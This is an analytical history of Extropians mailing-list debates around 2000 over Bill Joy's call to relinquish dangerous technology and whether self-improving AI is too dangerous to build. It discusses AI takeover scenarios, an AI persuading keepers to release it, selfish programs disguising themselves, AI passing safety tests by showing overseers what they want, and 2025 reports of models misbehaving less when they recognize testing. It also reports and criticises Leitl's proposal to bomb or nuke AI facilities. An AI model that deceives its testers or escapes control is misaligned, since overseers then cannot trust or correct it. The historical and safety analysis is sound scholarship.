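Joy acknowledged that enforcement would be difficult. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as laboratories, with new legal protection for the trade secrets inspectors would see. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He also noted that verification becomes harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work. Fabulich had just raised the same difficulty about AI by asking whether a ban would cover debuggers. Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to expose violations even if they would suffer greatly for it.

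Relinquishment therefore combined abstention by individuals with an enforced ban. Joy named no condition that would end it, so it was not a coordinated delay. Leitl, who wanted AI to wait, rejected permanent relinquishment that autumn. Joy also did not say which AI research had to stop. He kept working to make software more reliable and wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe that this work made the world more dangerous. Later that year the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, passed on a Wired report of one of his talks under a headline that described him as advocating common sense, not a ban on research. But his essay proposed limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, and it is hard to see how a society could do that without banning some research.

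### The list's reaction

Clark (2000), in *Luddites are everywhere!*, called the essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and found it a little sad that it came from the heart of Silicon Valley. Finney, in a message that Hanson quoted, called it a one-sided polemic that did not even spell out the dangers clearly. Finney also wrote, on 14 March, that bombing campaigns like Kaczynski's could seem completely justified to someone who expects humanity to be destroyed unless it changes course. He was discussing Joy's premises, which Leitl largely shared, and Leitl proposed bombing six months later.

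Ken Clements (2000), in *Re: Luddites are everywhere!*, was more welcoming. He expected the essay to be a "watershed event" because it told the public that these technologies were real. But he thought Joy had missed that self-organizing AI would get going somewhere whether or not anyone set out to build it, because nobody controlled the momentum of technology as a whole. This is a stronger claim than Vinge's, since Vinge thought competitors would choose to build superhuman machines, while Clements thought the machines might arrive without anyone choosing to build them.

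Part of the disagreement was over what counted as a catastrophe. Joy counted uploading among the dangers because he thought that people who moved their minds into machines might well lose their humanity. *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us*, a post of 13 March that survives without its sender's name, distinguishes the end of humans in their traditional form from the end of all minds like theirs. The writer explained that Extropians would oppose grey goo or a fatal plague but accepted that humanity might become entirely nonbiological. Some, like Moravec, did not even mind if robots replaced humans, since the robots would be humanity's "mind children", so they had little reason to want restraint.

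On 1 April Joy defended his views at a Stanford University symposium on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organized it. Leitl (2000) posted the programme and hoped to see other subscribers there. Kurzweil, Moravec and the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle were also on the panel, as Engelbart (2000) announced in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. Joy talked mostly about germs that a deranged person could engineer in a basement, and gave few details of how relinquishment would work.

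Spike Jones (2000), in *Re: Event on April 1*, reported the next day that Joy had done an admirable job before a hostile audience, and would have convinced more people if he had published his talk instead of the essay. Jones thought Merkle did far better, and Jones was no more of a Luddite than before, but he said Joy had strong arguments that needed an answer. He added that, in his own company's experience, "all philosophical arguments go out the window when there is money to be made." If Jones was right, Joy had good reason to worry about commercial development, but an oath was unlikely to restrain it.

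### More's answer

Max More invited people who had attended to send comments for an Extropy Institute web page. His own reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), appeared on 7 May. He was annoyed that Joy had apparently read little of what the Extropians and the Foresight Institute had written about these dangers over twelve years. He also argued that relinquishment could not work and that it was wrong.

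Max More argued that Joy's proposal could not work because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised large medical, material and military benefits. The world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. More thought that partial success would be worse than none, because cautious countries would disarm while hateful and authoritarian people kept working. He concluded that open societies should speed up their research so they could understand the dangers first and defend themselves.

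This is a reasonable argument about disease, since the knowledge needed to design a germ is also useful for stopping one. But More dismissed genetic engineering as an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI. For AI he asked for "preventative measures against rogue AIs" without saying what they might be. Someone who builds a powerful AI to defend against a rogue one has to control the defensive one, and if nobody knows how to do that, hurrying only brings the danger closer. More also proposed that humans absorb advances in computing into their bodies and organizations as they come, to avoid a contest between people and machines. That could work only if the advances came slowly enough to absorb.

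More called relinquishment "ethically appalling" because of the harm it would do to the billions of people who were sick, hungry or ageing. He described death from old age as the extinction of humanity one person at a time. He compared Joy to Pascal, who argued that belief in God is a good bet because the believer risks little and may gain everything. In More's view, Joy had skewed the comparison by ignoring the harm of stopping research and assuming that stopping would reduce the risk. That criticism is reasonable, but More's own conclusion depends on his estimate that global relinquishment had practically no chance of success.

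More also argued that even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice, because mere survival was not enough for him. The gap in his principles matters here, since they defend risking one's own life but not the lives of people who would rather survive. *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000), the press release he sent to the list on 18 May, left out his argument about survival and mentioned only dangerous hands, ageing and death.

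### Kurzweil's narrower version

Kurzweil had inspired Joy's fears and did not dismiss them. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. But he objected to giving up whole fields. Nanotechnology, he argued, was the result of a trend towards smaller parts throughout technology, so there was no single project to stop. Abandoning such a field would push it underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise. It would also be "economic suicide", a phrase he used again in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*.

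Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up particular designs. Nanotechnologists would not build devices that could copy themselves in a natural environment or that carried their own instructions for copying themselves. In Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each device would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, which could stop sending them. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance, so his proposal did not rely on researchers' consciences alone.

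He took some comfort from the history of computer viruses. People had once feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through, but defences had improved as the threat grew, and he put the damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He expected people to respond more intensely to anything deadlier. But defences against viruses improved because engineers could study each attack and repair the damage, and if a hard takeoff is possible, they would not have that chance after the first failure.

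Kurzweil did not give an equivalent rule for AI. The obvious candidate is a ban on building programs that can rewrite themselves without supervision, but Yudkowsky wanted to build one. This rule would be much narrower than a ban on AI, although inspectors would still have to tell forbidden programs from ordinary ones. In early 2001, Yudkowsky told the list in *Re: Bill Joy again* that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" and his remedies unworkable.

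### Was the danger too speculative?

Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer whose master's thesis was partly about self-replicating machines, doubted that they were as easy to make as Joy supposed. In May 2000, Toth-Fejel (2000) recalled in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* that he had once been depressed for months about grey goo, but recovered after others in the field found that it was hard to design. The mathematician John von Neumann had described a self-replicating machine half a century earlier, and nobody had yet built one. Toth-Fejel also thought designers could make harmful mutations impossible.

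Toth-Fejel thought AI even less predictable, because it required new science as well as new engineering. He argued that if people understood intelligence well enough to give it to machines, they would understand it well enough to increase their own. He said that Kaczynski, who expected either the machines or a small elite to end up in control, and Moravec, who expected robots to squeeze humans out, had both overlooked this possibility. He thought Joy's mistake was accepting Kaczynski's premises. But people might build an intelligent machine without understanding intelligence, for instance by simulating evolution or copying a scanned brain, the two methods Leitl expected to work. Toth-Fejel expected humanity to "muddle through with only a few major catastrophes".

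Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, doubted that anyone could foresee what a technology would do. In MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he recalled that engineers had built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to save money on machines, and that nobody had expected the Web. He said people still could not decide whether cars had been good for society, so they could hardly choose in advance which inventions to give up. He argued that faster chips were not smarter ones, and he saw no research on the horizon that would make computers intelligent. He thought society should wait to find out whether the dangers were more than imagined, and be ready to stop when danger was imminent.

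Dertouzos was right about the computers of 2000, and his objection is a good one against stopping all computer science because of a forecast. But if nobody can foresee the effects of research, nobody can be confident that a danger will become visible while there is still time to stop. He did not say what evidence would persuade him, or who would stop the research. His policy might work with a soft takeoff, and even with a hard one people could prepare by deciding in advance which results would count as a warning.

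### The Foresight guidelines

Transhumanists who accepted that nanotechnology was dangerous already had an alternative to relinquishment. When a subscriber said in March that he shared Joy's concern, Robert Bradbury replied that the dangers were well known and mentioned a draft policy that most people had not seen. The Foresight Institute, founded by Drexler, had held a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999 to write safety guidelines. Participants included Drexler, Merkle, Reynolds and Greg Burch, a lawyer and Extropian. Joy joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. The institute then published a revised version, dated June, for open review.

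Its central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could ensure this by making devices depend on an artificial "vitamin" not found in nature or on instructions broadcast from outside, or by setting a date on which the devices would stop working. They could also prevent a device from evolving by encrypting its blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it. The drafters hoped that researchers would adopt the rules voluntarily and that companies which did so would get cheaper insurance. They pointed to the American guidelines on recombinant DNA, under which privately funded laboratories had voluntarily submitted their experiments for review.

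The group did not endorse a treaty. It argued that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. But people who would ignore a treaty would also ignore voluntary guidelines, so the argument favours guidelines only if the law-abiding majority can use the technology to protect itself. It also depends on the evaders being able to develop the technology alone. The group still wanted the guidelines to become specific enough for a legal framework, perhaps with surprise inspections and stiff penalties.

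The lawyer Martine Rothblatt later objected that the guidelines asked for both specific rules and minimal regulation, although rules tend to multiply as they become more specific. Neil Jacobstein, who had led the revision, was still revising them in 2006, when he issued a sixth draft, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006). The guidelines were concrete, unlike Joy's proposal, but they worked by denying a device something it needed or by keeping it from changing. A seed AI has to change to do its job, and it might be clever enough to obtain what its designers withheld.

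### A builder who expected a war

Hugo de Garis led a group at Utah State University that designed what he called artificial brains. He agreed with Joy that such work might lead to human extinction, but he carried on with it. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) coined "artilect", short for artificial intellect, to mean a machine trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than a person. He argued that people could not be certain how artilects would treat them. Humans swat mosquitoes without marvelling at how intricate they are, and artilects might think as little of humans.

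De Garis predicted that the question of whether to build artilects would dominate the century. As household robots became cleverer with each new model, their owners would ask where it would end. "Cosmists" would see building artilects as humanity's destiny and almost as a religion, while "Terrans" would insist that the only way to keep the risk at zero was never to build them. He expected a war between the two sides late in the century to kill billions of people.

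He knew that readers would ask why he did not do something else. He answered that the prospect of building godlike creatures filled him with "religious awe" and drove him on despite the possible consequences. He said he felt "schizophrenic" because he wanted to make the brains as clever as he could but was terrified of what would follow if he succeeded. He noted that he would probably not live to see it. Elsewhere in the introduction he argued that the rise of such machines seemed unstoppable, because companies would profit from them and neither the United States nor China could let the other have more intelligent military robots.

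De Garis's awe explains his conduct but does not justify it, just as the fascination Joy described among the atomic scientists did not justify the bomb. A Cosmist could say that artilects would be worth more than the humans they replaced. If true, that would be a reason to build them, but de Garis was not sure enough of it to stop being afraid, and he would have been imposing the risk on billions of people who had not accepted it.

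De Garis's claim that nobody could stop the work looks more like a justification, but he undercut it himself. He made an exception for a mass political movement, predicted that one would form, and wrote that technology would let humanity build godlike machines "if it chooses". He also claimed to have largely pioneered his field, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that his leaving would make no difference. Even if others would have replaced him, he did not claim that his artilects would be safer than theirs. Yudkowsky did claim this about his own project, which gave him a reason to build it himself that de Garis lacked.

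A better defence for de Garis would be that his artificial brains were nowhere near an artilect in 2001, so stopping would have prevented little. He could also say that the public was more likely to listen to warnings from a practising brain builder. Neither defence would have held if his research had succeeded, and he did not say at what point he would stop.

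## Autumn 2000: is self-improving AI too dangerous to build?

De Garis compared people to mosquitoes but did not explain why a machine would go to the trouble of killing them. The Extropians took up that question in early September 2000, when a subscriber who posted as Zero Powers asked why an AI would want to be friendly to humans. He guessed that in the AI's place he would find such lesser minds unworthy of his time. The thread ran for about a month. Leitl argued that AI was dangerous in short, impatient posts, mostly in reply to J. R. Molloy, who wanted machine minds to arrive as soon as possible. Molloy wrote that even the extinction of all life on Earth "would be worth it" if it guaranteed the arrival of something wonderful enough to cause it by accident.

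### From breeding to extinction

Leitl did not believe that programmers could write a superhuman machine by hand. He expected people to copy one from the brain or to breed one with evolutionary algorithms, which make many copies of a program with random changes, test them and copy the best ones again. On 6 September he called breeding by far the easiest route to open-ended intelligence, and cited Molloy's own intelligence as proof that it worked.

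Breeders know that their program passed the tests, but unlike programmers, they don't know what each part is for. Leitl thought this unpredictability would also make an advanced AI worth having, because nobody would need the AI if a simple, predictable procedure could do its work. He therefore expected people to build and copy such machines in huge numbers despite the danger. An AI that could trade on the markets or run a factory would be worth a fortune, and with so many teams trying, someone would eventually succeed.

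He then argued that only one of these machines would matter, because the first to start improving itself would leave the others behind. Leitl compared this to the origin of life, when, after ages, one set of self-copying chemicals appeared by chance and spread through the primordial soup "like wildfire". He thought it very unlikely that even a billion AIs would all enter the runaway in the same minute. He asked what would happen if the winner needed only five minutes to take over the world's networks. A mind running a million times faster than a person would live through almost three thousand years in a day.

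The five minutes was an assumption, and the argument depends on it. If the runaway took five years, other AIs would have time to begin their own, and their owners would have time to react. Yudkowsky complained that Leitl had once raised many objections to runaway self-improvement while Yudkowsky was defending the idea alone against the "legions of Hansonians", the people who shared Hanson's doubts about sudden growth. Leitl did not remember doing so, and replied that the Hansonians were very probably wrong, "Unless we both are wrong, of course."

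Leitl then argued that the winner would have no reason to cooperate with people. Cooperation develops, he wrote, when the same parties meet repeatedly, can recognize one another and gain measurably from dealing together. Humans would not meet the last condition, because a far superior mind would gain as little from them as a person gains from an ant colony three streets away. Molloy replied that smart people often work for rich, dumb ones, and mentioned Henry Ford's supposed habit of hiring people cleverer than himself. Leitl answered, "Do you work for rabbits?" He did not expect gratitude either. When Samantha Atkins wondered whether an AI might value humans as its creators, he asked whether she felt any attachment to cyanobacteria, which are humanity's ancestors too.

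Economists have a standard objection to this. A country that is better than its neighbour at making everything can still gain from trade, because time spent on one product is time it cannot spend on another. An AI might likewise pay people to do minor work and concentrate on harder things itself. But people need land, food and energy to live, and the AI could use the land and energy itself. If someone's work were worth less to the AI than the resources that person lived on, the AI would gain more by taking the resources, unless something stopped it. Leitl assumed, but did not show, that human work would be worth so little.

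Leitl accepted that his conclusion depended on how fast AIs grew. On 5 October he told Hanson that if they grew slowly, it would make sense for them to return people's kindness, but if they grew fast, humans were only "reabsorbable scaffold". He recommended caution until someone knew which it would be. Hanson replied that it was hard to argue against caution, and that he believed AIs would grow slowly enough to learn to reciprocate.

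Finally, Leitl argued that people would die without the machine hating them. An AI can copy itself much faster than anyone can build new computers, so the copies would soon fill all the available hardware and compete for it. The less fit would disappear, as in nature, and Leitl expected the copies that reproduced best to survive. He pictured a mind that needed a star's entire output in its infancy, and mocked the idea that it might find one small planet hard to sterilize. He expected all biological life to go extinct as a "side effect" of the AIs' ordinary activity.

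### Breeding, owning and testing

Molloy accepted that people would breed AIs and thought breeding would solve the problem. On 5 September Molloy proposed making millions of them, letting the friendliest reproduce and terminating the rest. Molloy thought generations of culling would make them more trustworthy than any person by the time they surpassed humans.

Leitl asked how anyone would supervise a billion AIs and guarantee that none would turn hostile in any possible situation, and said he had no idea how to do it. He also cited undecidability, the mathematical result that no general method can determine what every possible program will do. Proofs are still possible for particular programs designed to be easy to check, but bred programs are unlikely to be easy to check. Culling also acts only on behaviour that the breeders observe, so an AI that behaved well in every test but badly in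 some untested situation would reproduce along with the others. Leitl thought the average friendliness of the population was irrelevant, since only the AI that entered the runaway counted, and he asked Molloy to explain why that one would stay friendly.

Andrew Lias, another subscriber, raised a different difficulty. If breeders selected AIs for trying to keep humanity alive and as happy as possible, he asked, what would stop such an AI from rewiring people's brains so that they could feel nothing but bliss? He admitted the example was a science-fiction cliché, but worried that any definition of friendliness might have consequences that people were not clever enough to foresee. Molloy replied that the AI would more likely explain the benefits of meditation.

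Goertzel had a better version of Molloy's argument. In a message that Brian Atkins forwarded to the list on 2 October, he wrote that AIs on the internet would not grow up among predators and prey. People would keep the ones that were useful to them, so the AIs would have no built-in urge for aggression. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a bred AI to be vicious simply because natural evolution rewards violence. But Leitl's AIs compete for hardware after they escape human control, when human preferences no longer decide which of them survive.

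Goertzel's own work raised a similar problem. His company was developing AI programs called Webminds, which he thought he could make compassionate by programming them to be happier when those around them were happy. Simulations had supported his hunch that a community of compassionate Webminds would work well together. But he expected a single selfish Webmind among them to have an advantage and "make itself king", and others to copy its selfishness. He thought the compassionate ones would have to shun it, but admitted that selfish programs would learn to disguise themselves. He was still optimistic, mainly because Webminds could change themselves much faster than humans can.

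Molloy then answered that his robot would be friendly because he had bought it. Leitl replied that nobody could own something significantly smarter than themselves. He argued that a robot able to protect its owner from a superhuman enemy would have to be flexible and unpredictable, because the enemy could exploit a predictable one. The owner would then be unable to tell the robot from the enemy. He added that whatever makes an AI powerful also makes it less friendly. This is too strong as a general rule, because a machine can be unpredictable in its methods but reliable in its aims, much as a good chess player makes surprising moves but always tries to win. Leitl doubted whether anyone could breed such reliable aims. He told Molloy that he was trying hard to think of ways to make AI friendly and had found none.

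Molloy also believed that greater intelligence would bring greater compassion, as Yudkowsky had in 1996. When Samantha Atkins said that nobody could program truly smart robots always to be friendly, Molloy answered, "We won't know until we try." He reasonably asked Leitl how he could know what AIs would do. Experiments would have helped with much of the dispute, for instance by showing whether breeding produced anything intelligent, or whether culling made simple programs more cooperative. But Leitl was worried about an AI that had left human control, and an experiment that produced one might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

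Subscribers also disagreed about whether people could run such experiments safely. James Rogers thought developers could limit an AI's resources until they had plans for emergencies, and that the limited AI would still be very useful. Fabulich replied that an AI much smarter than its keepers would eventually persuade them to release it, and that one that could not communicate would be useless.

### Yudkowsky's conditions for going ahead

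Yudkowsky agreed with more of Leitl's argument than Molloy did. When another subscriber asked what motive an AI could have for exterminating billions of people, Yudkowsky answered that it would need none. The danger, he said, was that it would see no particular difference between humans and other matter, and "use us for spare parts". He also rejected the idea that an AI would naturally value diversity or feel gratitude, because those were human attitudes and somebody would have to explain how they got into its code.

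Yudkowsky disagreed with Leitl about where an AI's goals come from. An AI would have the goal of being friendly, he wrote, "Because the programming team put it there". He did not expect it to resent serving people, since resentment had evolved to protect humans from exploitation and a designed mind need not have it. He thought the programmers should be honest and friendly towards the AI, but not in exchange for the same treatment. People who saw it as an adversary would be tempted to give it reasons they did not accept themselves, which it would later see through. He also did not want to guard it with strict rules, because a well-made AI would not want to exploit a loophole.

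Leitl (2000) thought Yudkowsky was right to avoid evolutionary algorithms. He described Yudkowsky's plan as making a "pet god" that would reach power first and keep every rival from following it. But he warned that an AI that kept rewriting itself would keep producing variation, and then "Darwin really really wants to come in through every back door".

Yudkowsky asked why the winning AI would want to diversify into competing kinds, since doing so would not help it survive, be happy or be friendly. Leitl replied that it would not need to want to, because anything that copies itself imperfectly when resources are limited is subject to natural selection, and an AI that spread across space would have to copy itself. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about copying, because computers can check a copy against the original and discard any that differ. The Foresight Institute was recommending a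 similar safeguard for nanomachines that year. But exact copying does not help with changes that an AI makes to itself on purpose, and a seed AI has to make such changes.

Leitl and Yudkowsky disagreed less about the institute's project than their quarrel suggests. In September Leitl wrote that he had no trouble with it and was "sleeping quite safely", provided that Yudkowsky did not copy biology or use evolutionary algorithms. Leitl also believed that nobody could write a superhuman AI by hand, so he presumably felt safe because he expected the project to fail. On 2 October he asked Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins to reconsider whether they would end up with what they meant to build, especially if they turned to evolutionary methods. Atkins replied that the institute had no plans to use them "at this point".

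Yudkowsky's answer that day was his clearest account in the exchange of when he would go ahead. He wrote that his plan did not require him to judge such questions without experience. Before "the Big One", the programmers would have watched the AI's goals in operation and seen whether it misinterpreted or twisted their suggestions. He wanted it to show a genuine spirit of friendliness, to find reasonable, friendly answers in ambiguous cases that nobody had specified, and to remain friendly after at least one unaided change of philosophy or mental architecture. If it was then clearly more altruistic than the programmers, and smarter about what altruism meant, he asked, "why not go for it?"

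These conditions were an improvement on de Garis, who named no point at which he would stop. The most valuable one required friendliness to survive a major change, which is the property a self-rewriting machine most needs. But one success would not show that friendliness would also survive the hundredth change, which a much more capable mind would make. The programmers would also have trouble judging whether the AI understood altruism better than they did. If it disagreed with them about a moral question, it might be wiser than they were, or something might have gone wrong.

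His conditions were also hard to reconcile with what he had written a month earlier. On 5 September Yudkowsky had told Michael Lorrey that proper oversight required an overseer more intelligent than the seed AI, and that one does not do "research" on controlling an AI but gets it right the first time. Those statements fit the 2 October plan only if the tests take place while the AI is still less capable than the programmers, and then the results are weak evidence of what it will do later. An AI that had learned what the programmers wanted to see could also pass the tests by showing it to them.

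### Finney's list of assumptions

The same day, Finney listed what had to be true before an AI that someone had bred could end the world. He was responding to Leitl's willingness to use force against the builders. Finney named four factual assumptions:

1. The breeding produces some kind of AI.
2. The AI does not hit a bottleneck while improving itself.
3. The superintelligent AI wants to wipe out humans.
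4. It succeeds.

He added that this also had to be a bad thing.

He doubted all four. Decades of effort had failed to produce anything near human-level AI. An evolved AI might be friendly, or at least find people useful. He did not think superior intelligence guaranteed victory, since the AI would have physical handicaps and "Super-intelligence is not omnipotence".

Finney gave no probabilities, but some invented ones show how his four assumptions combine. If each assumption has a 50 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about 41 per cent. So someone who thinks each step at least as likely as not could consider extinction either a remote possibility or nearly an even bet.

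Leitl claimed only that the AI would wipe out humans in the course of pursuing something else, not that it would want to. A fairer wording of the list's third assumption is that the AI acts in ways that would kill people unless they stop it, which is easier to believe. Giving that assumption and the AI's success an 80 per cent chance each, while keeping 50 per cent for the first two assumptions, raises the total from 6 per cent to 16.

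A probability of extinction as low as 6 per cent is a strong argument against bombing a laboratory, because the attack would certainly do harm and in about fifteen cases out of sixteen there would have been no extinction to prevent. Finney argued only against such attacks, telling Leitl that "You have to be awfully sure of yourself" to contemplate such final actions. The same risk would still justify a great deal of inspection, testing and patience, since with six billion people alive in 2000, a 6 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to about 375 million expected deaths.

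Yudkowsky could have answered with his figure of 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million a year. If a successful AI immediately ended all those deaths, and waiting removed the danger completely, then waiting up to about seven years would be worthwhile at a 6 per cent risk of extinction, and up to about 45 years at 41 per cent. Both assumptions are generous, and the calculation leaves out people not yet born, whose loss would make extinction far worse. Still, even a low estimate can justify some years of caution, and Finney's doubts alone were no reason to carry on as before.

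Finney's most original point was that a brain becomes more complex as it becomes more intelligent, so its complexity might grow faster than its ability to understand itself. Each improvement would then be harder to find than the last, and progress would fizzle out. Molloy said that this made no sense, because a smarter brain is better at seeing how to improve itself. That is true but does not answer Finney, who was asking whether the brain's ability would grow faster than the difficulty of the task.

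If each gain in intelligence makes possible another half as large, the total never exceeds twice the first gain, and the AI stalls. If each gain makes possible another at least as large, nothing in the process stops it. A post from the 1998 discussion of takeoff had described the development of a seed AI as a series of sharp jumps and bottlenecks. Its writer expected improvement to be either easy or very hard at any given moment, and admitted to guessing where the first bottleneck would come. So an AI might well stall, as Finney suspected, but nobody could promise that it would stall before it became dangerous.

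Finney had also argued that people were not clever enough to build a human-level AI, or they would have done it already. Leitl replied on 3 October that nobody needs to be very intelligent to create intelligence, because co-evolution is "dirt stupid, yet it came up with us". This was a good answer to Finney's doubt about building such an AI, but it made his doubt about self-improvement harder to dismiss. If people breed an AI without understanding it, the AI has no special insight into its own workings either, and may be no better than they were at redesigning itself. It could continue the breeding at high speed, but that would be trial and error, and Leitl did not show that the process would be fast enough to outrun everyone. He said he wished he could know that AI was as far off as Finney thought.

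The list disagreed most about whether human extinction would be bad. Finney distinguished grey goo from an "expanding, curious, exploratory" new form of life. He thought that being replaced by a far more conscious intelligence might not be entirely evil from a sufficiently detached viewpoint, but stressed that he was not saying it should happen. Samantha Atkins replied that humans were already such a form of life, and that ending humanity instead of transforming it was "as bad as it gets". Hanson sided with Finney, arguing that anyone who values things for reasons other than their having human DNA must allow that they might prefer AIs.

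Hanson was right about that, but the possibility is little comfort in the case Leitl described. Leitl's AIs survive by copying themselves and seizing resources, and nothing in that competition rewards being conscious or curious. Someone willing to accept extinction for the sake of a richer mind would also need a reason to expect the winning AIs to have one.

### How the premises fared

Developers now make AI in a way that neither Leitl nor Yudkowsky planned for. They write a fairly short program for a neural network, which is a large web of simple calculations, and then train it on enormous amounts of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, a little at a time, in whatever direction reduces its errors. Further training rewards answers that people or other programs rate highly. Leitl was right that nobody could write a mind by hand and that it would consist mostly of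 data, with relatively little code. But training calculates which way to adjust the network, whereas evolution tries random changes, and the networks do not compete with one another for survival in the open.

Evolutionary methods are still used, in a smaller role. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. It sped up part of the code that Google uses to train its Gemini models, on which AlphaEvolve itself runs, and cut their training time by about 1 per cent. This is a limited form of self-improvement, since people chose the task and the gain was far smaller than in Leitl's five-minute scenario.

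If AIs do not breed, Leitl loses his main reason to expect them to compete for resources regardless of what their makers intend. Others have since argued for a similar danger without relying on evolution. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that any sufficiently powerful system that has goals and can foresee the results of its actions will try to improve itself, whether it is a neural network or the product of a genetic algorithm. On this view, the danger depends on whether training produces systems with lasting goals of their own, and on what those goals are.

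Some results from 2025 suggest that developers do not fully control this. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans. This resembles Lias's worry in 2000 that selecting for one thing would bring unforeseen consequences. Developers do test their models before release, as Yudkowsky proposed to do. But OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that models sometimes recognized that they were being tested and misbehaved less when they did.

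Leitl's claim that the first AI to improve itself would eliminate its rivals has not come true so far. By autumn 2026 several companies had models of similar ability, and each new one soon had competitors. This is closer to Finney's prediction in the passage Leitl answered on 3 October. Finney expected gradual progress, with companies putting each better AI to work immediately and the public arguing about the dangers long before a superhuman machine appeared. He thought society might then decide to restrict the research.

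## Autumn 2000: who could stop it, and by what means?

Finney was content to let society decide later whether to restrict AI research, but Leitl already had a method in mind. In late September 2000, another subscriber told him that if self-improving AI was possible, people might have to accept that it was inevitable. The subscriber imagined some 20,000 young people working on it in dormitories and living rooms around the world, with their programs encrypted and hidden, and asked Leitl whether he thought he could fight a religion and win.

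Leitl replied that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if there was a convincing threat. He thought this should be standard procedure for any technology that could end the world, and he compared himself to the Peacers, the rulers in one of Vinge's novels who suppress advanced research by force. When the other subscriber likened the plan to de Garis's war over artilects, Leitl said he disliked where the logic was leading and that there must be a more constructive way out.

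Yudkowsky answered on 29 September under the heading "Eugene's nuclear threat". He said that Leitl would thankfully never have authority over nuclear weapons, so the dispute that followed was about principle. Both thought that a self-improving AI might kill everyone and that the first one would probably outpace its rivals, but they disagreed about whether anyone could have the right to stop the people building one.

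### Do the builders know best?

Yudkowsky first asked whether Leitl was so sure he knew better than the people running the facility. He imagined a team that had created an AI, spent a long time trying to make it friendly, and believed the chances were as good as they would ever be. Leitl, who would not have written the code, would be overruling people with far more experience.

The strength of this objection depends on how the team made its AI. Programmers who designed a mind piece by piece would know things about it that no outsider could easily learn. But Leitl expected the dangerous AIs to be bred, and an inspector could read the test results as well as the breeders could. The objection therefore applies more strongly to Yudkowsky's own project than to the projects Leitl feared most.

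A team may believe its chances of success are as good as they will ever be, and those chances may still be poor. If it thinks it has one chance in ten, it should go ahead only if waiting would be worse, and that depends on nanotechnology, war and politics, about which AI programmers have no special knowledge. James Rogers, who sympathized with Leitl's worry but not with his remedy, doubted that the builders had thought much about what would happen after they built the AI. On 2 October, in a message that Brian Atkins quoted, Rogers wrote that most of them seemed to plan on flipping a switch and watching the universe change, which he considered close to gross negligence. Atkins replied that the Singularity Institute planned nothing so careless.

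### "Not a policy decision"

Yudkowsky told Leitl that a constructive way out already existed. One group would create one mind, and that mind would create the Singularity. He wrote that the dynamics of technology and intelligence determined this, so it was "not a policy decision", and no one, including him, could change it. He accepted that voting and laws are the only known way for people who must deal with one another repeatedly to live together. But he thought that an engineering decision made only once was better left to the engineer, and that more politics would reduce the chance of a good outcome.

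Leitl also expected a single winner, but he drew the opposite conclusion. Even if only one group creates the decisive mind, a government might still affect which group does so, when, and what tests it has to pass first. Yudkowsky needed to show that governments could influence none of these, but he only asserted it.

His point about repetition is also weaker than it looks. People who make the same kind of decision many times can learn from the bad ones, which is a good reason to leave such decisions to whoever is on the spot. Nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone, so a decision that could lead to one needs more checking in advance. Many countries already require wider agreement for changes that are hard to undo, such as constitutional amendments. Yudkowsky was right that a vote cannot show whether a design is stable. But the engineer has no better claim than the people who would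 die to decide how much risk to accept on behalf of six billion people, because that is not an engineering question.

Samantha Atkins (apparently no relation to Brian) disliked nuclear threats as much as Yudkowsky did. But on 30 September she pointed out that many teams would be trying to create such an AI, and asked why he supposed a white-hat team would succeed before a black-hat or grey-hat one. She also did not expect only one AI to matter. Two days later J. R. Molloy, the subscriber who wanted to breed friendly AIs, asked why everyone talked about "the" AI when human intelligence is spread across billions of people.

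If Samantha Atkins was right about the number of teams, Yudkowsky's advice to trust the engineer leaves out the difficulty that nobody can choose the engineer. Brian Atkins had raised the question of who would build the first AI in June, during an exchange about de Garis. He thought it would be useful to discuss how much of the risk people could manage, how it compared with the risk of having no AI, and whom they would prefer as the first developer.

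### Whom Yudkowsky trusted

Yudkowsky said he was not just defending his own place on a research team. He would trust the benevolence of Eric Drexler, or of Fabulich and other subscribers. He would also trust the good intentions of any AI programmer who had not specifically shown themselves untrustworthy, and the engineering competence of any successful team that showed a basic concern with Friendly AI. He wrote that it was natural to believe nobody but oneself is trustworthy, but that this belief could lead only to endless infighting.

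Eighteen months earlier he had told den Otter that he would not trust any human, himself included, with the power of the first upload. The two statements are compatible if the engineers build the mind but do not rule through it. But the engineers would choose its original goals, and by his account those goals would determine everyone's future, so he was still trusting them with great power.

He also asked too little of a successful team. A team might build a working superhuman AI without learning how to keep it friendly. "Basic concern" is a low standard, because a team could care sincerely about friendliness and still misunderstand it.

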